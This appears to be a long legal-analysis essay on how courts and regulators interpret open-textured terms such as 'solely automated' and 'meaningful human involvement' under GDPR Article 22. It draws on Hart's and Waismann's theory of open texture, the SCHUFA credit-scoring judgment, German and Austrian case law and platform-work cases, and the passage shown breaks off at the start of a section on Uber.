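# How courts interpret open-textured AI terms: human review, explanation and fairness in binding law

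## Open-textured terms and how they become binding law

Laws on artificial intelligence and automated decisions rely heavily on general words. They require organisations to treat personal data "fairly", to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, and to keep a human involved in decisions with serious effects. Courts and regulators must then decide what those words mean for a particular credit score, hiring tool or benefits system. Much of the case law comes from Europe, under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018.

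A hypothetical lender uses software to score loan applications and mark some for refusal. A clerk opens each marked file, looks at the score and confirms the refusal 200 times a day, which leaves less than two and a half minutes per applicant in an eight-hour day. The clerk can overrule the software and has done so twice this year. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". A human took part in every one of these refusals, but it is unclear whether the clerk's part was meaningful. That word does not appear in Article 22. European regulators introduced it in guidance, and British legislators have since put it into *Automated individual decision-making*, a section of the United Kingdom's version of the GDPR, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Neither the guidance nor the section sets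 a number of minutes per file or a rate at which a reviewer should disagree with the software.

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes staff who "rubber stamp" a computer's proposal because they lack the time, context or skills to judge the individual case. Some may also follow the computer to reduce their responsibility. The study calls the general tendency to believe computers or follow their advice "automation bias".

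### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in 1945. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a word as open-textured if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts determine whether the word applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying, and a metal that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. English speakers have never decided whether "cat" or "gold" applies in such cases because they have never had to.

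Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. Everyday use of vague words such as "heap" and "pink" fluctuates, and more accurate rules can reduce the fluctuation. Shapiro and Roberts give the example of agreeing to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. In Waismann's view, no such agreement removes open texture, because nobody knows beforehand where doubt will arise. The clerk's case has both features. How long a reviewer must look at a file is vague, and a legislator could fix that by requiring five minutes. But the lender might then install a second program that reads the file and writes the clerk a persuasive summary in favour of refusal. If the clerk spends the full five minutes on the summary, the rule doesn't settle whether the clerk has reviewed the file, because its drafters never considered this situation.

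Technology often exposes open texture by separating things that used to go together. Shapiro and Roberts quote Simon Blackburn's example of the word "mother". The word is not vague, but its meaning does not settle who the mother is once one woman can produce the ovum, another carry the foetus and a third bring up the child. The same is arguably true of "decision". When a bank manager signed a refusal letter in 1960, he or she had normally weighed the application too, so nobody needed to ask which of the two acts made the refusal the manager's decision. With scoring software, someone can sign a refusal letter when no person has weighed the application.

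The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law using an imaginary rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. Hart (1958) observed that the rule plainly covers a motor car, then asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He argued that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases", in which someone has to make a decision that the words do not determine. In the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart gave two reasons why better drafting cannot remove the penumbra. Legislators do not know all the combinations of facts that the future will bring, so they have not fully settled what they want. Whoever banned cars from the park chose quiet over the convenience of motorists, but had not considered whether to put quiet ahead of a child's pleasure in an electric toy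 car.

Philosophers still disagree about how much of Waismann's concept of open texture Hart kept. In *Closing In on Open Texture*, Thornton cautions against reading the strict concerns of Waismann's philosophy of language into Hart's legal idea. In *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, Ben-Yami argues that Waismann was wrong to treat open texture as the possibility of vagueness. Hart's practical sense is enough for studying judgments. In that sense, a term has open texture when neither its wording nor its past use settles how it applies to an unforeseen case.

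The American legal theorist Lon Fuller posed a more serious challenge to Hart. As *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts, Fuller maintained that the language of a rule can never determine a legal outcome by itself, even in core cases. His counterexample was a working military truck that a group of citizens wants to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, but one must know the rule's purpose to say whether it forbids the memorial. Fuller's point matters in practice in EU law because the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, routinely considers a provision's purpose as well as its words. On the words alone, the lender can argue that its processing was not "solely" automated because a person confirmed each refusal. But a judge who asks why legislators restricted automated decisions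 may find the clerk's click irrelevant.

Hart also saw that legal terms differ in how much of their range is penumbra. A rule against killing has a wide core and a narrow fringe of exceptions such as self-defence. A duty to charge a "fair rate" or take "due care" is clear only at the extremes, which Hart thought rate regulators were unlikely to meet in practice. "Fairly" and "meaningful" are terms of this second kind. Review by a clerk who never opens the file is plainly not meaningful, and review by a panel that decides every application afresh without seeing the score plainly is, but most lenders will have arranged something in between.

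### Rules and standards

Legislators can choose how much of a law's content to settle in advance. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of this choice, defines a rule as a law whose content officials fix before people act, and a standard as a law whose content is decided afterwards, when someone judges what they did. For example, a speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. Rules take more work to make, because someone has to study the activity and choose the number. Standards take more work to follow and apply, because each driver has to guess what a court would think reasonable and each court has to work it out again. People are also more likely to comply with a rule when they can easily find out what it requires.

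The cost side of the argument fits in one inequality. Let a rule cost *R* to make and *r* each time someone applies it, and let a standard cost *S* to make and *s* to apply, with *R* greater than *S* and *s* greater than *r*. Over *n* applications the rule is cheaper when

*n* > (*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*).

In an invented example, a rule that costs €1 million more to write and saves €50 of legal work each time it is applied pays for itself after 20,000 uses. The clerk confirms about 44,000 refusals in a working year of 220 days, so on frequency alone, a law on automated credit decisions should contain rules.

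The case for standards is that lawmakers cannot foresee every situation a law will govern. An early rule, in Hart's phrase, settles future issues "in the dark", as a five-minute minimum would have done if written before anyone had thought of machine-written summaries. A rule need not be cruder than a standard, however. Kaplow separates when a law gets its content from how detailed that content is, so a rule with twenty conditions and exceptions is still a rule.

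A standard can also become more like a rule over time. Hart noted that where courts treat earlier decisions as precedents, a judgment on what due care required in one case works much like a regulation for the next. How much easier a standard becomes to follow therefore depends on how judges write. Other lenders learn what to copy or avoid if a court identifies which feature of the clerk's review was inadequate, but they have to guess again if it merely weighs "all the circumstances". Hart also described a technique in which a specialist body defines the fair rate for an industry and the state withholds penalties until the definition exists. The EU's legislators adopted only half of that approach for data protection. They asked specialist regulators to advise on the GDPR's general terms, but let them impose fines from the first day, whether or not the advice had been issued.

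### What the GDPR provides

*The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) describes parts of the GDPR as principles-based regulation, vague in places and aspirational. Most of the GDPR's duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The person whose data it processes is the "data subject". In the example, the lender is the controller and the loan applicant is the data subject.

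Article 5(1)(a) of the GDPR, the most general of the relevant provisions, requires controllers to process personal data "lawfully, fairly and in a transparent manner". The GDPR does not define fairness, though Article 5(2) requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that they have complied.

Articles 13, 14 and 15 concern information and differ mainly in timing. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data directly from the person, and requires the information at that moment. Article 14 covers data from another source, such as a credit bureau, and generally allows up to a month. Article 15 lets a person ask at any time what data the controller holds and how it uses them. All three use the same wording to require the controller to disclose that it uses automated decision-making of the kind Article 22 covers and, "at least in those cases", to provide meaningful information about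 the logic involved, the significance and the expected consequences for the person. A notice under Article 13 usually goes out before any decision has been made, so it can only describe the system in general. An applicant who invokes Article 15 may already have been refused and want to know what produced the refusal.

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Article 22(2) allows such a decision if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) requires the controller to provide safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express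 one's point of view and to contest the decision. Article 22(4) allows these decisions to be based on sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and in both cases only with safeguards.

Human involvement matters at two points under Article 22, and they are easy to confuse. A person's involvement before the decision can take the case outside the article. If the article applies and permits the decision, a person must be available afterwards to review it for anyone who asks. The lender in the example is relying on the clerk to keep its refusals outside the article. If the clerk's involvement is not enough, each of the 200 daily refusals needs an exception under Article 22(2), and the lender must have staff ready to hear objections.

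Recital 71 is part of the preamble, where the legislators explain their purposes in numbered paragraphs. It gives two examples of what Hart would have called plain cases, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. It also calls for appropriate statistical procedures and for measures against error and discriminatory effects. Its safeguards include a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", which Article 22(3) does not list. Whether this wording creates an enforceable right depends on the legal status of recitals.

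The wording may soon change. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU announced that member states had agreed a position on amending the data protection rules (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported the next day that negotiations between the EU institutions would follow (*EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

### Whom each source binds

The articles of the GDPR bind everyone within their scope. Because the GDPR is an EU regulation, it applies directly in each member state, and regulators and courts must apply it. The applicant can therefore rely on Article 22 against the lender without waiting for a national statute.

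Recitals impose no duties of their own, but judges use them to interpret the articles. Hoofnagle and colleagues note that the Court of Justice sometimes refers to recitals in data protection cases, though they find recitals even less determinate than the articles. An applicant who relies only on recital 71 to demand an explanation can therefore argue about what Articles 15 and 22 mean, but has no separate claim under the recital.

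The best-known guidance on automated decisions is the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). The Working Party, which brought the national regulators together until the European Data Protection Board replaced it in 2018, described itself as an advisory body, and its guidelines do not bind lenders or judges. They carry weight because the regulators who wrote them also impose the fines. According to recital 143, the right to go to court against a regulator does not extend to non-binding opinions and advice. A lender that thinks the regulators have misread Article 22 must therefore either follow the guidelines or ignore them and challenge any decision a regulator then makes against it.

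That decision, unlike the guidance, is binding. Each member state's data protection authority can order a controller to change or stop its processing and can fine it. The order binds only the controller it is addressed to, so other lenders can only infer how the authority would treat them. The controller may appeal to a national court, which under recital 143 should have full power to examine the facts and the law. When authorities in several countries disagree over a cross-border case, the European Data Protection Board can issue a decision that binds those authorities.

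Courts can also decide the question without a regulator's involvement, because the applicant may sue the lender directly. A national judgment binds the parties. Lower courts usually follow their own country's supreme court, which some legal systems require and others leave to habit. A judgment from Amsterdam does not bind a court in Vienna.

Only the Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the GDPR for the whole Union, and it does so mostly through preliminary rulings. A national court that needs an answer on a point of EU law suspends the case and refers the question; a court of last resort must in principle do so unless the answer is already clear. The Court of Justice interprets the provision, and the national court applies that interpretation to the facts. The ruling binds the court that referred the question, and in practice every other court and authority in the Union has to read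 the provision the same way. British courts left this arrangement at the end of 2020. They may consider later rulings but don't have to follow them.

For open-textured terms, this division of labour means that the Court of Justice can rule that human involvement must have a real influence on the outcome, and leave a national court, such as the one in Wiesbaden, to determine whether a particular clerk had that influence. Preliminary rulings also normally apply retroactively, because the Court of Justice explains what a provision has meant since it took effect. A controller can therefore learn years later that it was in breach all along. Hart made the same point about standards in general, that people may discover what was required of them only after a court has found against them.

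The opening words of Article 22 show how long the process can take. A "right not to be subject" to automated decisions could mean that such decisions are prohibited, or only that people can object to them. If they are prohibited, the lender needs an exception before it automates anything. If people can only object, it can carry on until an applicant complains. As Mike (2026) recounts in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, the Working Party's guidelines read the article as a prohibition and a minority of scholars read it as a right to object, until the Court of Justice held in December 2023, in its SCHUFA judgment on credit scoring, that it is a prohibition in principle. The GDPR had by then applied for five and a half years, during which no court had been obliged to accept the regulators' reading.

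### Operational meaning

A binding interpretation may still be of little use. If the Court of Justice declared that "human involvement must be meaningful", its ruling would bind every court in Europe, but the lender still wouldn't know whether its clerk's involvement was meaningful. A term has operational meaning if an organisation can tell before it acts whether its system complies, different tribunals reach the same result on similar facts, and a breach has consequences serious enough to change what organisations do.

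The conditions follow the legislators' own aims. In the preamble to the GDPR, the legislators called for more "legal and practical certainty" (recital 7), consistent and homogenous application of the rules throughout the Union (recital 10), and strong enforcement and equivalent sanctions in every member state (recitals 7, 11 and 13). They also acknowledged that the previous law, a 1995 directive, had not prevented fragmentation or legal uncertainty (recital 9).

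A rule is predictable if lenders can tell whether it covers the arrangements most of them use. Hart's penumbra of uncertain cases never disappears, and a lender that chooses to operate at the edge of a rule accepts some risk. Agreement between courts should be judged by their results, because two courts may recite the same formula and still decide the same facts differently.

A term can meet one condition well and another poorly. The 1995 directive contained many of the GDPR's requirements, but Hoofnagle and colleagues report that few companies complied because the fines were so low. In 2017 the French regulator fined Facebook €150,000, the maximum it could impose, for tracking users for advertising. A large company can treat a penalty of that size as a running cost, however clear the duty is. The GDPR raised the maximum fine for breaches of any of the articles described above to €20 million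 or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Legal requirements can also be predictable even when authorities disagree about them. Suppose the Austrian authority expects a full written explanation of every automated refusal, a neighbouring country's authority accepts a standard leaflet, and both say so openly. A lender in either country knows what to do, but applicants with identical refusals receive different treatment. Something close to this has happened with Article 15. Mike cites a review of the case law by Metikoš and Ausloos, who found national courts divided on whether the duty to explain the logic applies only to decisions under Article 22 or more widely. Judges can also agree on a result that was hard to predict. After hearing three days of evidence about a clerk's working habits, they might all find that the clerk's review was a formality, although the lender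 could not have foreseen this from anything published at the time.

Heavy penalties do not make up for an unclear duty, and may make its effects worse. A lender that fears a fine of 4 per cent of turnover, but cannot tell how to avoid it, will probably adopt whatever looks most like compliance. It may give up a lawful scoring system, or hire a second clerk to countersign the first clerk's decisions, which may not change any refusals.

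## When a score counts as an automated decision

The lender in the example runs its own scoring software. Many real lenders buy scores from a credit agency, so one company calculates the score and another sends the refusal letter. The agency can then say that it only supplies a number, and the lender can say that its staff decide. Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies to either company depends on which act is the "decision".

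In its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice held that Article 22(1) applies only if three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects.

Even simple processing can count as an automated decision. Mike recounts a 2019 case in which the Finnish data protection ombudsman applied Article 22 to Svea Ekonomi, a credit company whose system excluded applicants based only on an age limit. A decision can also count as automated when employees wrote the rules. Foodinho, a food delivery platform, argued that its system was not solely automated because staff had set the parameters by hand. The Italian data protection authority rejected this argument in 2021 because nobody considered individual cases once the system was running.

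### The SCHUFA case

Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21* reproduces the judgment. A lender refused a loan to a consumer, whom the Court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA predicts whether people will repay by grouping them with others who have similar characteristics and assuming they will behave as those others have.

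OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and, in broad terms, how it calculates scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. According to PayTechLaw's *ECJ on data processing practices of credit agencies*, SCHUFA argued that, at most, a customer might make an automated decision, for example by refusing a contract solely because of the score.

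OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and OQ appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. In October 2021 that court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

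The Court of Justice said yes. On the first condition, it observed that the GDPR does not define "decision", but that the article covers acts that significantly affect a person as well as acts with legal effects. Under Recital 71, a decision "may include a measure". The Court concluded that "decision" was broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.

The Court dealt with "solely" in a single paragraph. All sides accepted that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics, and the Wiesbaden court had described the score as automated in its question. The judges therefore looked for human involvement in how the score was calculated, where there was none, and not in how the loan application was handled. Noguera writes that a bank employee took the final decision to refuse OQ, but the Court never mentions this employee in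 its own reasoning. Because the Court treated the score itself as the decision, nothing the employee did afterwards could make it less automated. The Court therefore did not address how thorough a human review has to be.

The employee's conduct still mattered indirectly, under the third condition, because a score that the bank ignored would not affect anyone. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases, and the Court of Justice held that such a score affects the applicant at least significantly. The Court of Justice did not have to decide how much reliance is enough, because the referring court had already specified strong reliance in its question.

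In support of this reading, the Court reasoned that if SCHUFA's calculation were mere preparation and only the bank could take a "decision", an applicant would have no right to obtain the logic of the score from SCHUFA under Article 15(1)(h). She might have that right against the bank, but the bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. With three parties involved, the Court saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22, leaving a gap in legal protection. Mike also credits the Court with rejecting SCHUFA's claim to trade secrecy, but the judgment mentions that claim only when setting out the facts.

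An agency in SCHUFA's position therefore may not produce such scores unless it can rely on one of the exceptions in Article 22(2). The Wiesbaden court had identified only one possible basis for an exception, Paragraph 31 of Germany's federal data protection law. It doubted that this was sufficient because the paragraph regulates the use of scores and not their calculation. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court, adding that any national exception must also respect the GDPR's general principles and its rules on when processing is lawful.

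### A prohibition or a right to object

Mike names Tosoni (2021) and Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) among the minority of scholars who read Article 22(1) as a right that has no effect until someone invokes it. The word "right" supports their view, as does the article's position in the GDPR's chapter on the rights of data subjects, directly after the right to object in Article 21.

The Court of Justice held in SCHUFA that Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle, so a controller can breach it even if nobody has invoked it. The Court pointed to Article 22(2) and recital 71, which allow solely automated decisions only in listed cases. One of these is explicit consent, which a lender would have no reason to obtain if it could automate refusals until an applicant objected. The Court also relied on the article's purpose of protecting people from the particular risks of automated processing,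 including discriminatory effects. Mike adds that requiring people to find out about an automated decision and then object to it would mainly burden those least able to do so.

A prohibition also lets a regulator stop a system before it makes a decision about anyone. The Austrian data protection authority did much the same in August 2020, when it opened a case on its own initiative and banned a public employment system more than four months before its planned nationwide launch.

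### German courts and the proof of reliance

The Court of Justice based its ruling on the Wiesbaden court's finding about how banks behave. Other courts must make their own findings, and they disagree about what evidence they need. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reviewed the German cases about two years after the ruling and found that courts of first instance tended to side with consumers, while higher regional courts sided with SCHUFA.

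In March 2025 the regional court in Bamberg inferred strong reliance on the score from its commercial use and from letters that banks had written. It accepted that the score need not be the only reason for a refusal. The court barred SCHUFA from producing and passing on the claimant's score by exclusively automated means, and awarded €1,000 in damages.

A month later the regional court in Bayreuth presumed that businesses rely on the score, because they pay for it and SCHUFA has a central role in the credit market. SCHUFA could have rebutted the presumption, but the court found that it had not. The claimant had also documented several refusals, some of which mentioned the score. The judges thought it very unusual for a lender in automated mass-market business to grant credit despite a negative SCHUFA result, though other factors might count for more in large loans. They awarded €3,000 for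 several breaches. The judgment, LG Bayreuth (2025), also describes how SCHUFA raises or lowers a basic score according to the customer's industry and the type of transaction. A score adjusted in this way is closer to a decision on the application than a general rating is.

In May 2024, the regional court in Leipzig had gone furthest by holding that an abstract risk of determining influence was enough. SCHUFA announced that it would appeal all three judgments.

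The higher regional courts in Nuremberg and Munich have required specific evidence that the score determined the lender's decision to refuse the particular claimant. They note that the Court of Justice created no general presumption, and that German lending rules require banks to consider income, collateral and assets as well. However, PayTechLaw reports disagreement over how strictly these rules bind lenders in ordinary consumer credit, especially for very small loans and "buy now, pay later" services.

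The higher courts are right that the Court of Justice made no presumption, but their demand for proof about the individual refusal is hard to reconcile with the SCHUFA judgment. There, the Court relied on the general practice of banks and did not ask why the lender had refused OQ.

The demand is also hard for claimants to meet. In LG München II (2025), a regional court held that a company does not have to explain a score's logic if there is no decision under Article 22. An applicant who wants the explanation must therefore prove reliance first, but the bank holds the evidence. In OLG München (2025), the higher regional court required a claimant who wants to stop SCHUFA from using particular characteristics to set out a specific breach, including which data SCHUFA actually used. An explanation would include that information. The Court of Justice had tried to ensure that applicants could get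 information from at least one of the two companies, but under this approach many will get it from neither because they lack proof.

PayTechLaw said the Wiesbaden court had yet to give its final judgment in the original proceedings. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the Wiesbaden court ruled on 19 November 2025 that SCHUFA had to explain the factors and weights behind one consumer's score of 85.96 per cent, which preceded the rejection of a loan application.

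### The Austrian jobseeker algorithm

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, waited for the SCHUFA ruling and decided *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023) two weeks after it, on 21 December 2023. The case concerned AMAS, a statistical system that the public employment service, the AMS, had been developing since 2016. AMAS estimated the probability that a jobseeker would be in work for a certain number of days within a certain period. It used age group, gender, nationality group, education, health impairments, caring duties, occupation, earlier career, the regional labour market and the length of the person's case with the AMS. It did not use motivation, addiction, debts or housing.

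The system sorted jobseekers into groups with high, medium and low prospects. As VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* explains, the AMS intended to give the most support to the middle group. Under its internal guidelines, advisers were to treat the result as a starting point, discuss it with the jobseeker, record any disagreement and make the final assignment themselves.

The data protection authority banned the system from January 2021 unless the AMS could show a suitable legal basis by then. It argued that the guidelines were only internal instructions, and that some advisers might rely on the computed result alone. In December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban. It held that Article 22 covers only decisions made without any human intervention, and that the guidelines and staff training kept the final decision with the advisers.

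The Verwaltungsgerichtshof rejected that reading. In SCHUFA, too, someone other than the scoring agency had made the final decision, so the advisers' last word could not by itself take AMAS outside Article 22. The judges accepted that training might show advisers did not rely exclusively on the system, but training did not rule out that the system's result was decisive. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof set aside the lower court's judgment because that court had not established which other factors advisers would consider, how much weight they would give them, or how they would use the system's result.

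In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice was concerned about three-party arrangements, in which one company calculates the score and another acts on it. The AMS did both, but the Austrian judges applied the same test without discussing the difference. If other courts also extend SCHUFA this way, the lender in the example cannot avoid the ruling by bringing its scoring in-house.

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court nevertheless ruled in favour of the AMS again. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court found that advisers kept full authority to decide and could override the system using additional information. This is weaker evidence than was needed to answer the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's questions, because advisers who may depart from a recommendation may still follow it nearly every time. Better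 evidence would have been hard to find, since the ban had prevented the nationwide launch and there was no record of how advisers behaved in regular use. The ruling also came too late for the project. VOL.AT reports that the AMS had to delete everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020, losing most of an investment of about €2.5 million, and that its head ruled out a revival.

Another Austrian court has since read SCHUFA more broadly. In a credit case appealed to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), the lower court held that a claimant need not show that a contract failed because of the score, only that the score was decisive for such contracts. The higher regional courts in Nuremberg and Munich would presumably have rejected the same claim.

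### How strong is "strongly"?

The Court of Justice arguably replaced one open term with another. Lawyers now argue about whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score instead of whether the score is a "decision". The English text of the judgment adds to the uncertainty by also referring to a score that plays a "determining role". A factor can weigh strongly with a lender without determining the outcome, so an English reader may see two different thresholds. The German text, which is authentic because German was the language of the case, uses *maßgeblich* in both places, a word that can mean anything from "important" to "decisive".

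The ruling shifted the question from whether a score is a "decision", a dispute about meaning that evidence couldn't settle, to how heavily a lender relies on the score. Reliance is partly a question of fact, which lending instructions, case files and refusal statistics can help to answer. The ruling also settles the clearest cases. A lender that refuses nearly everyone with a low score can't stop Article 22 from applying by having an employee confirm each refusal.

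The term is harder for the agency to apply, because its legal position depends on how its customers use the score, which it may not be able to observe. SCHUFA may sell the same score to a bank that rejects everyone below a cut-off and to another that uses it only to decide how closely to check payslips. Under the Court's wording, calculating the score is a decision in the first case and probably not in the second.

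Statistics also have limits. Suppose three lenders each handle 1,000 applications and report how often they "follow the score", meaning that they refuse a loan after a low score or grant one after an adequate score. Their rates are 99, 80 and 55 per cent.

| | Lender A | Lender B | Lender C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that agree with the score | 99% | 80% | 55% |
| Applicants with a low score | 20 | 200 | 200 |
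| Of these, refused | 10 | 200 | 200 |
| Applicants with an adequate score | 980 | 800 | 800 |
| Of these, refused | 0 | 200 | 450 |
| Refusal rate after a low score | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Lender A has by far the highest agreement rate because almost all its applicants score well and get loans, but it still lends to half of those with low scores. Lenders B and C refuse every low-scoring applicant. They agree with the score less often only because they also turn away many people with adequate scores, perhaps for lack of income. The Court of Justice relied on a finding about what banks do after an insufficient score, which is the last row of the table. On that measure, Lender C is much closer than Lender A to the banks in SCHUFA.

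If the percentages measured how often applicants were refused after a low score, SCHUFA would settle the 99 per cent case, at least where the score was the reason for the refusals. At 80 per cent, courts following the approach taken in Bamberg and Bayreuth would probably find reliance, while the higher regional courts would still ask about the individual refusal. None of these rulings settles the 55 per cent case. A court would at least need to know how often the lender refuses other applicants. If it refuses 50 per cent of those with adequate scores, a low score seems to make little difference.

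Even a refusal rate of 100 per cent does not prove that a lender used the score. Someone with three unpaid loans will usually have a low score, and a loan officer who never saw the score might refuse the application because of those loans. One test would be to give officers a sample of old files with the scores removed. If they still refused 195 of Lender B's 200 low-scoring applicants, the score would have changed very few outcomes.

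That would not necessarily clear the lender. An officer who rejects an application as soon as they see the score draws strongly on it, even if a careful reading of the file would have led to the same result. The applicant still has a reason to want the score explained, because the officer acted on it. A court therefore has to find out how the lender reaches its decisions, which it cannot learn from an agreement rate.

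### Significant effects and repeated decisions

Article 22 does not cover an automated decision if its effect on the person is too small. A refused loan is clearly significant, as the credit example in recital 71 shows. In the AMAS case, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof left the question of significance open. The lower court still had to establish whether the score largely determined a jobseeker's group and whether this significantly affected the jobseeker.

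The threshold is harder to apply to platform work, where software makes many small decisions about the same person. Mike describes 2021 judgments on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, in which the Amsterdam District Court held that temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and the allocation of rides did not have the lasting impact that Article 22 requires. Ola's automated fines on drivers did qualify, because they worked as sanctions and altered the drivers' contractual rights. Italy's data protection authority applied Article 22 to the system that the delivery company Deliveroo used to rank its riders. The ranking determined who could book delivery slots at peak hours, though no single slot was decisive.

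Mike proposes that courts and regulators should ask whether successive automated steps have a significant combined effect. He builds on work by Binns and Veale (2021), who pointed out that it is often unclear which step in an automated chain is the decision, and whether to measure each outcome or the total. If an automated ranking causes a driver to miss one €8 ride every working day, a court that considers each ride separately would see only a trivial loss, even though the driver loses €2,000 over 250 days.

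Counting steps together fits the Court of Justice's concern about circumvention, since a company could otherwise split one important decision into many unimportant ones. The approach has less support than Mike suggests when he presents it as a consistent response by national courts and regulators. The Amsterdam court declined to treat ride allocation as significant, and SCHUFA concerned a single score and its effect on loan applications. Mike expects claimants to struggle mainly with evidence, because they would have to document the loss of income or access over time.

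Mike also proposes distinguishing "transactional non-selection" from "positional assessment". A driver who is not offered a particular ride misses one opportunity but keeps the same standing on the platform, while one whom the system flags, fines or moves down a ranking is worse placed from then on. In his view, only such downgrading can cross the threshold, and only if the person cannot readily reverse it and it determines access to something substantial, such as income, credit or public benefits.

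The line explains the Uber, Ola and Deliveroo decisions well, but it cannot serve as a general test. If an online lender automatically refuses an application and keeps no record of it, the refusal looks like a single non-selection, because the applicant's standing is unchanged. Yet the legislators chose this kind of refusal as an example of a significant decision in recital 71. The same is true of a job application that software rejects once. A single refusal can be significant if enough depends on it, even if the person's standing stays the same.

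It is also unclear how the two proposals fit together. If one missed ride never counts but a year of missed rides may, someone has to decide how many are enough. SCHUFA suggests a way to avoid choosing a number. If a platform stores a low reliability rating for a driver and consults it each time it allocates a ride, the rating works much like a credit score. A court could then treat the rating itself as the decision and the resulting lost rides as its effects. A driver who loses the same number of rides because other cars were closer has no such rating to challenge.

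## When human involvement counts as meaningful

SCHUFA left open how thorough a human review has to be. The detail comes from regulators, national courts and an earlier Court of Justice judgment about airline passengers.

### The regulators' criteria

Most later decisions start from the Article 29 Working Party's 2017 guidelines. The Working Party wrote that a controller must make sure oversight of a decision is meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The reviewer needs "the authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data.

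In the guidelines' examples, a decision is still solely automated if staff routinely apply computer-generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result, but not if the system in effect makes a recommendation and a person takes other factors into account before deciding. The Working Party also told controllers to record how much human involvement there is, and at what stage, in the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing.

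A lender can check in advance whether the clerk has authority by looking at the job description and at whether the software lets the clerk change a result. Competence is harder to establish. "All the relevant data" could mean the applicant's credit file, the payslips attached to the application, or whatever the applicant would have said in a phone call. The guidelines also leave open whether a reviewer who has authority must ever use it. The example about actual influence suggests that what the reviewer does in practice matters, but a clerk who always agrees with the software may be copying it or checking it carefully and finding it right.

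National authorities have had to fill these gaps. Mike describes a Portuguese decision of May 2021 on a university that planned to use exam-monitoring software. The software would analyse webcam footage of each student and score the likelihood of cheating, and professors would then decide whether to investigate. The university argued that there was no automated decision because the professors had the final say. The Portuguese data protection authority disagreed because the university had given professors no guidance on interpreting the scores and no criteria for their own decision, so they might end up routinely confirming the system's result.

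The Spanish authority was easier to satisfy. In January 2021 it found that CaixaBank's customer profiling fell outside Article 22 because employees used their own judgement in the credit and pricing decisions they based on the profiles. It still fined the bank a total of €6 million for not properly informing customers about the profiles and for relying on invalid consent. In 2022 it reached the same conclusion about the dating app Grindr, whose staff analysed automated signals before deciding whether to remove content or block an account. Mike doubts that such a finding would be sound for a service that moderates millions of items a day, where staff may have no real opportunity to disagree with the automated signals.

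These decisions don't strictly conflict, since the Portuguese authority assessed a plan and the Spanish one assessed staff already at work. But a lender reading both will struggle to tell whether its reviewers need written criteria or only need to use their judgement.

In September 2019, the Administrative Court of Lazio stated the underlying principle more forcefully in a dispute over software that Italy's education ministry used to assign teachers to schools. It held that automation may play only "a merely auxiliary and instrumental role" in public decisions, and that even a perfect procedure cannot replace an official's own inquiry and judgement (Biber 2024, *Between Humans and Machines*). But an official who has the last word can still follow the software every time, as the Austrian advisers could.

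### Uber's risk team in two courts

Courts in Amsterdam have examined this question more fully than any others. Drivers supported by the App Drivers & Couriers Union, a British trade union, sued Uber and Ola there for information about the companies' algorithms. In one case, four drivers wanted to know why Uber had permanently closed their accounts for alleged fraud. They were entitled to an explanation of the logic behind the closures only if Article 22 covered them, so the case depended on what Uber's staff had done before the accounts were closed.

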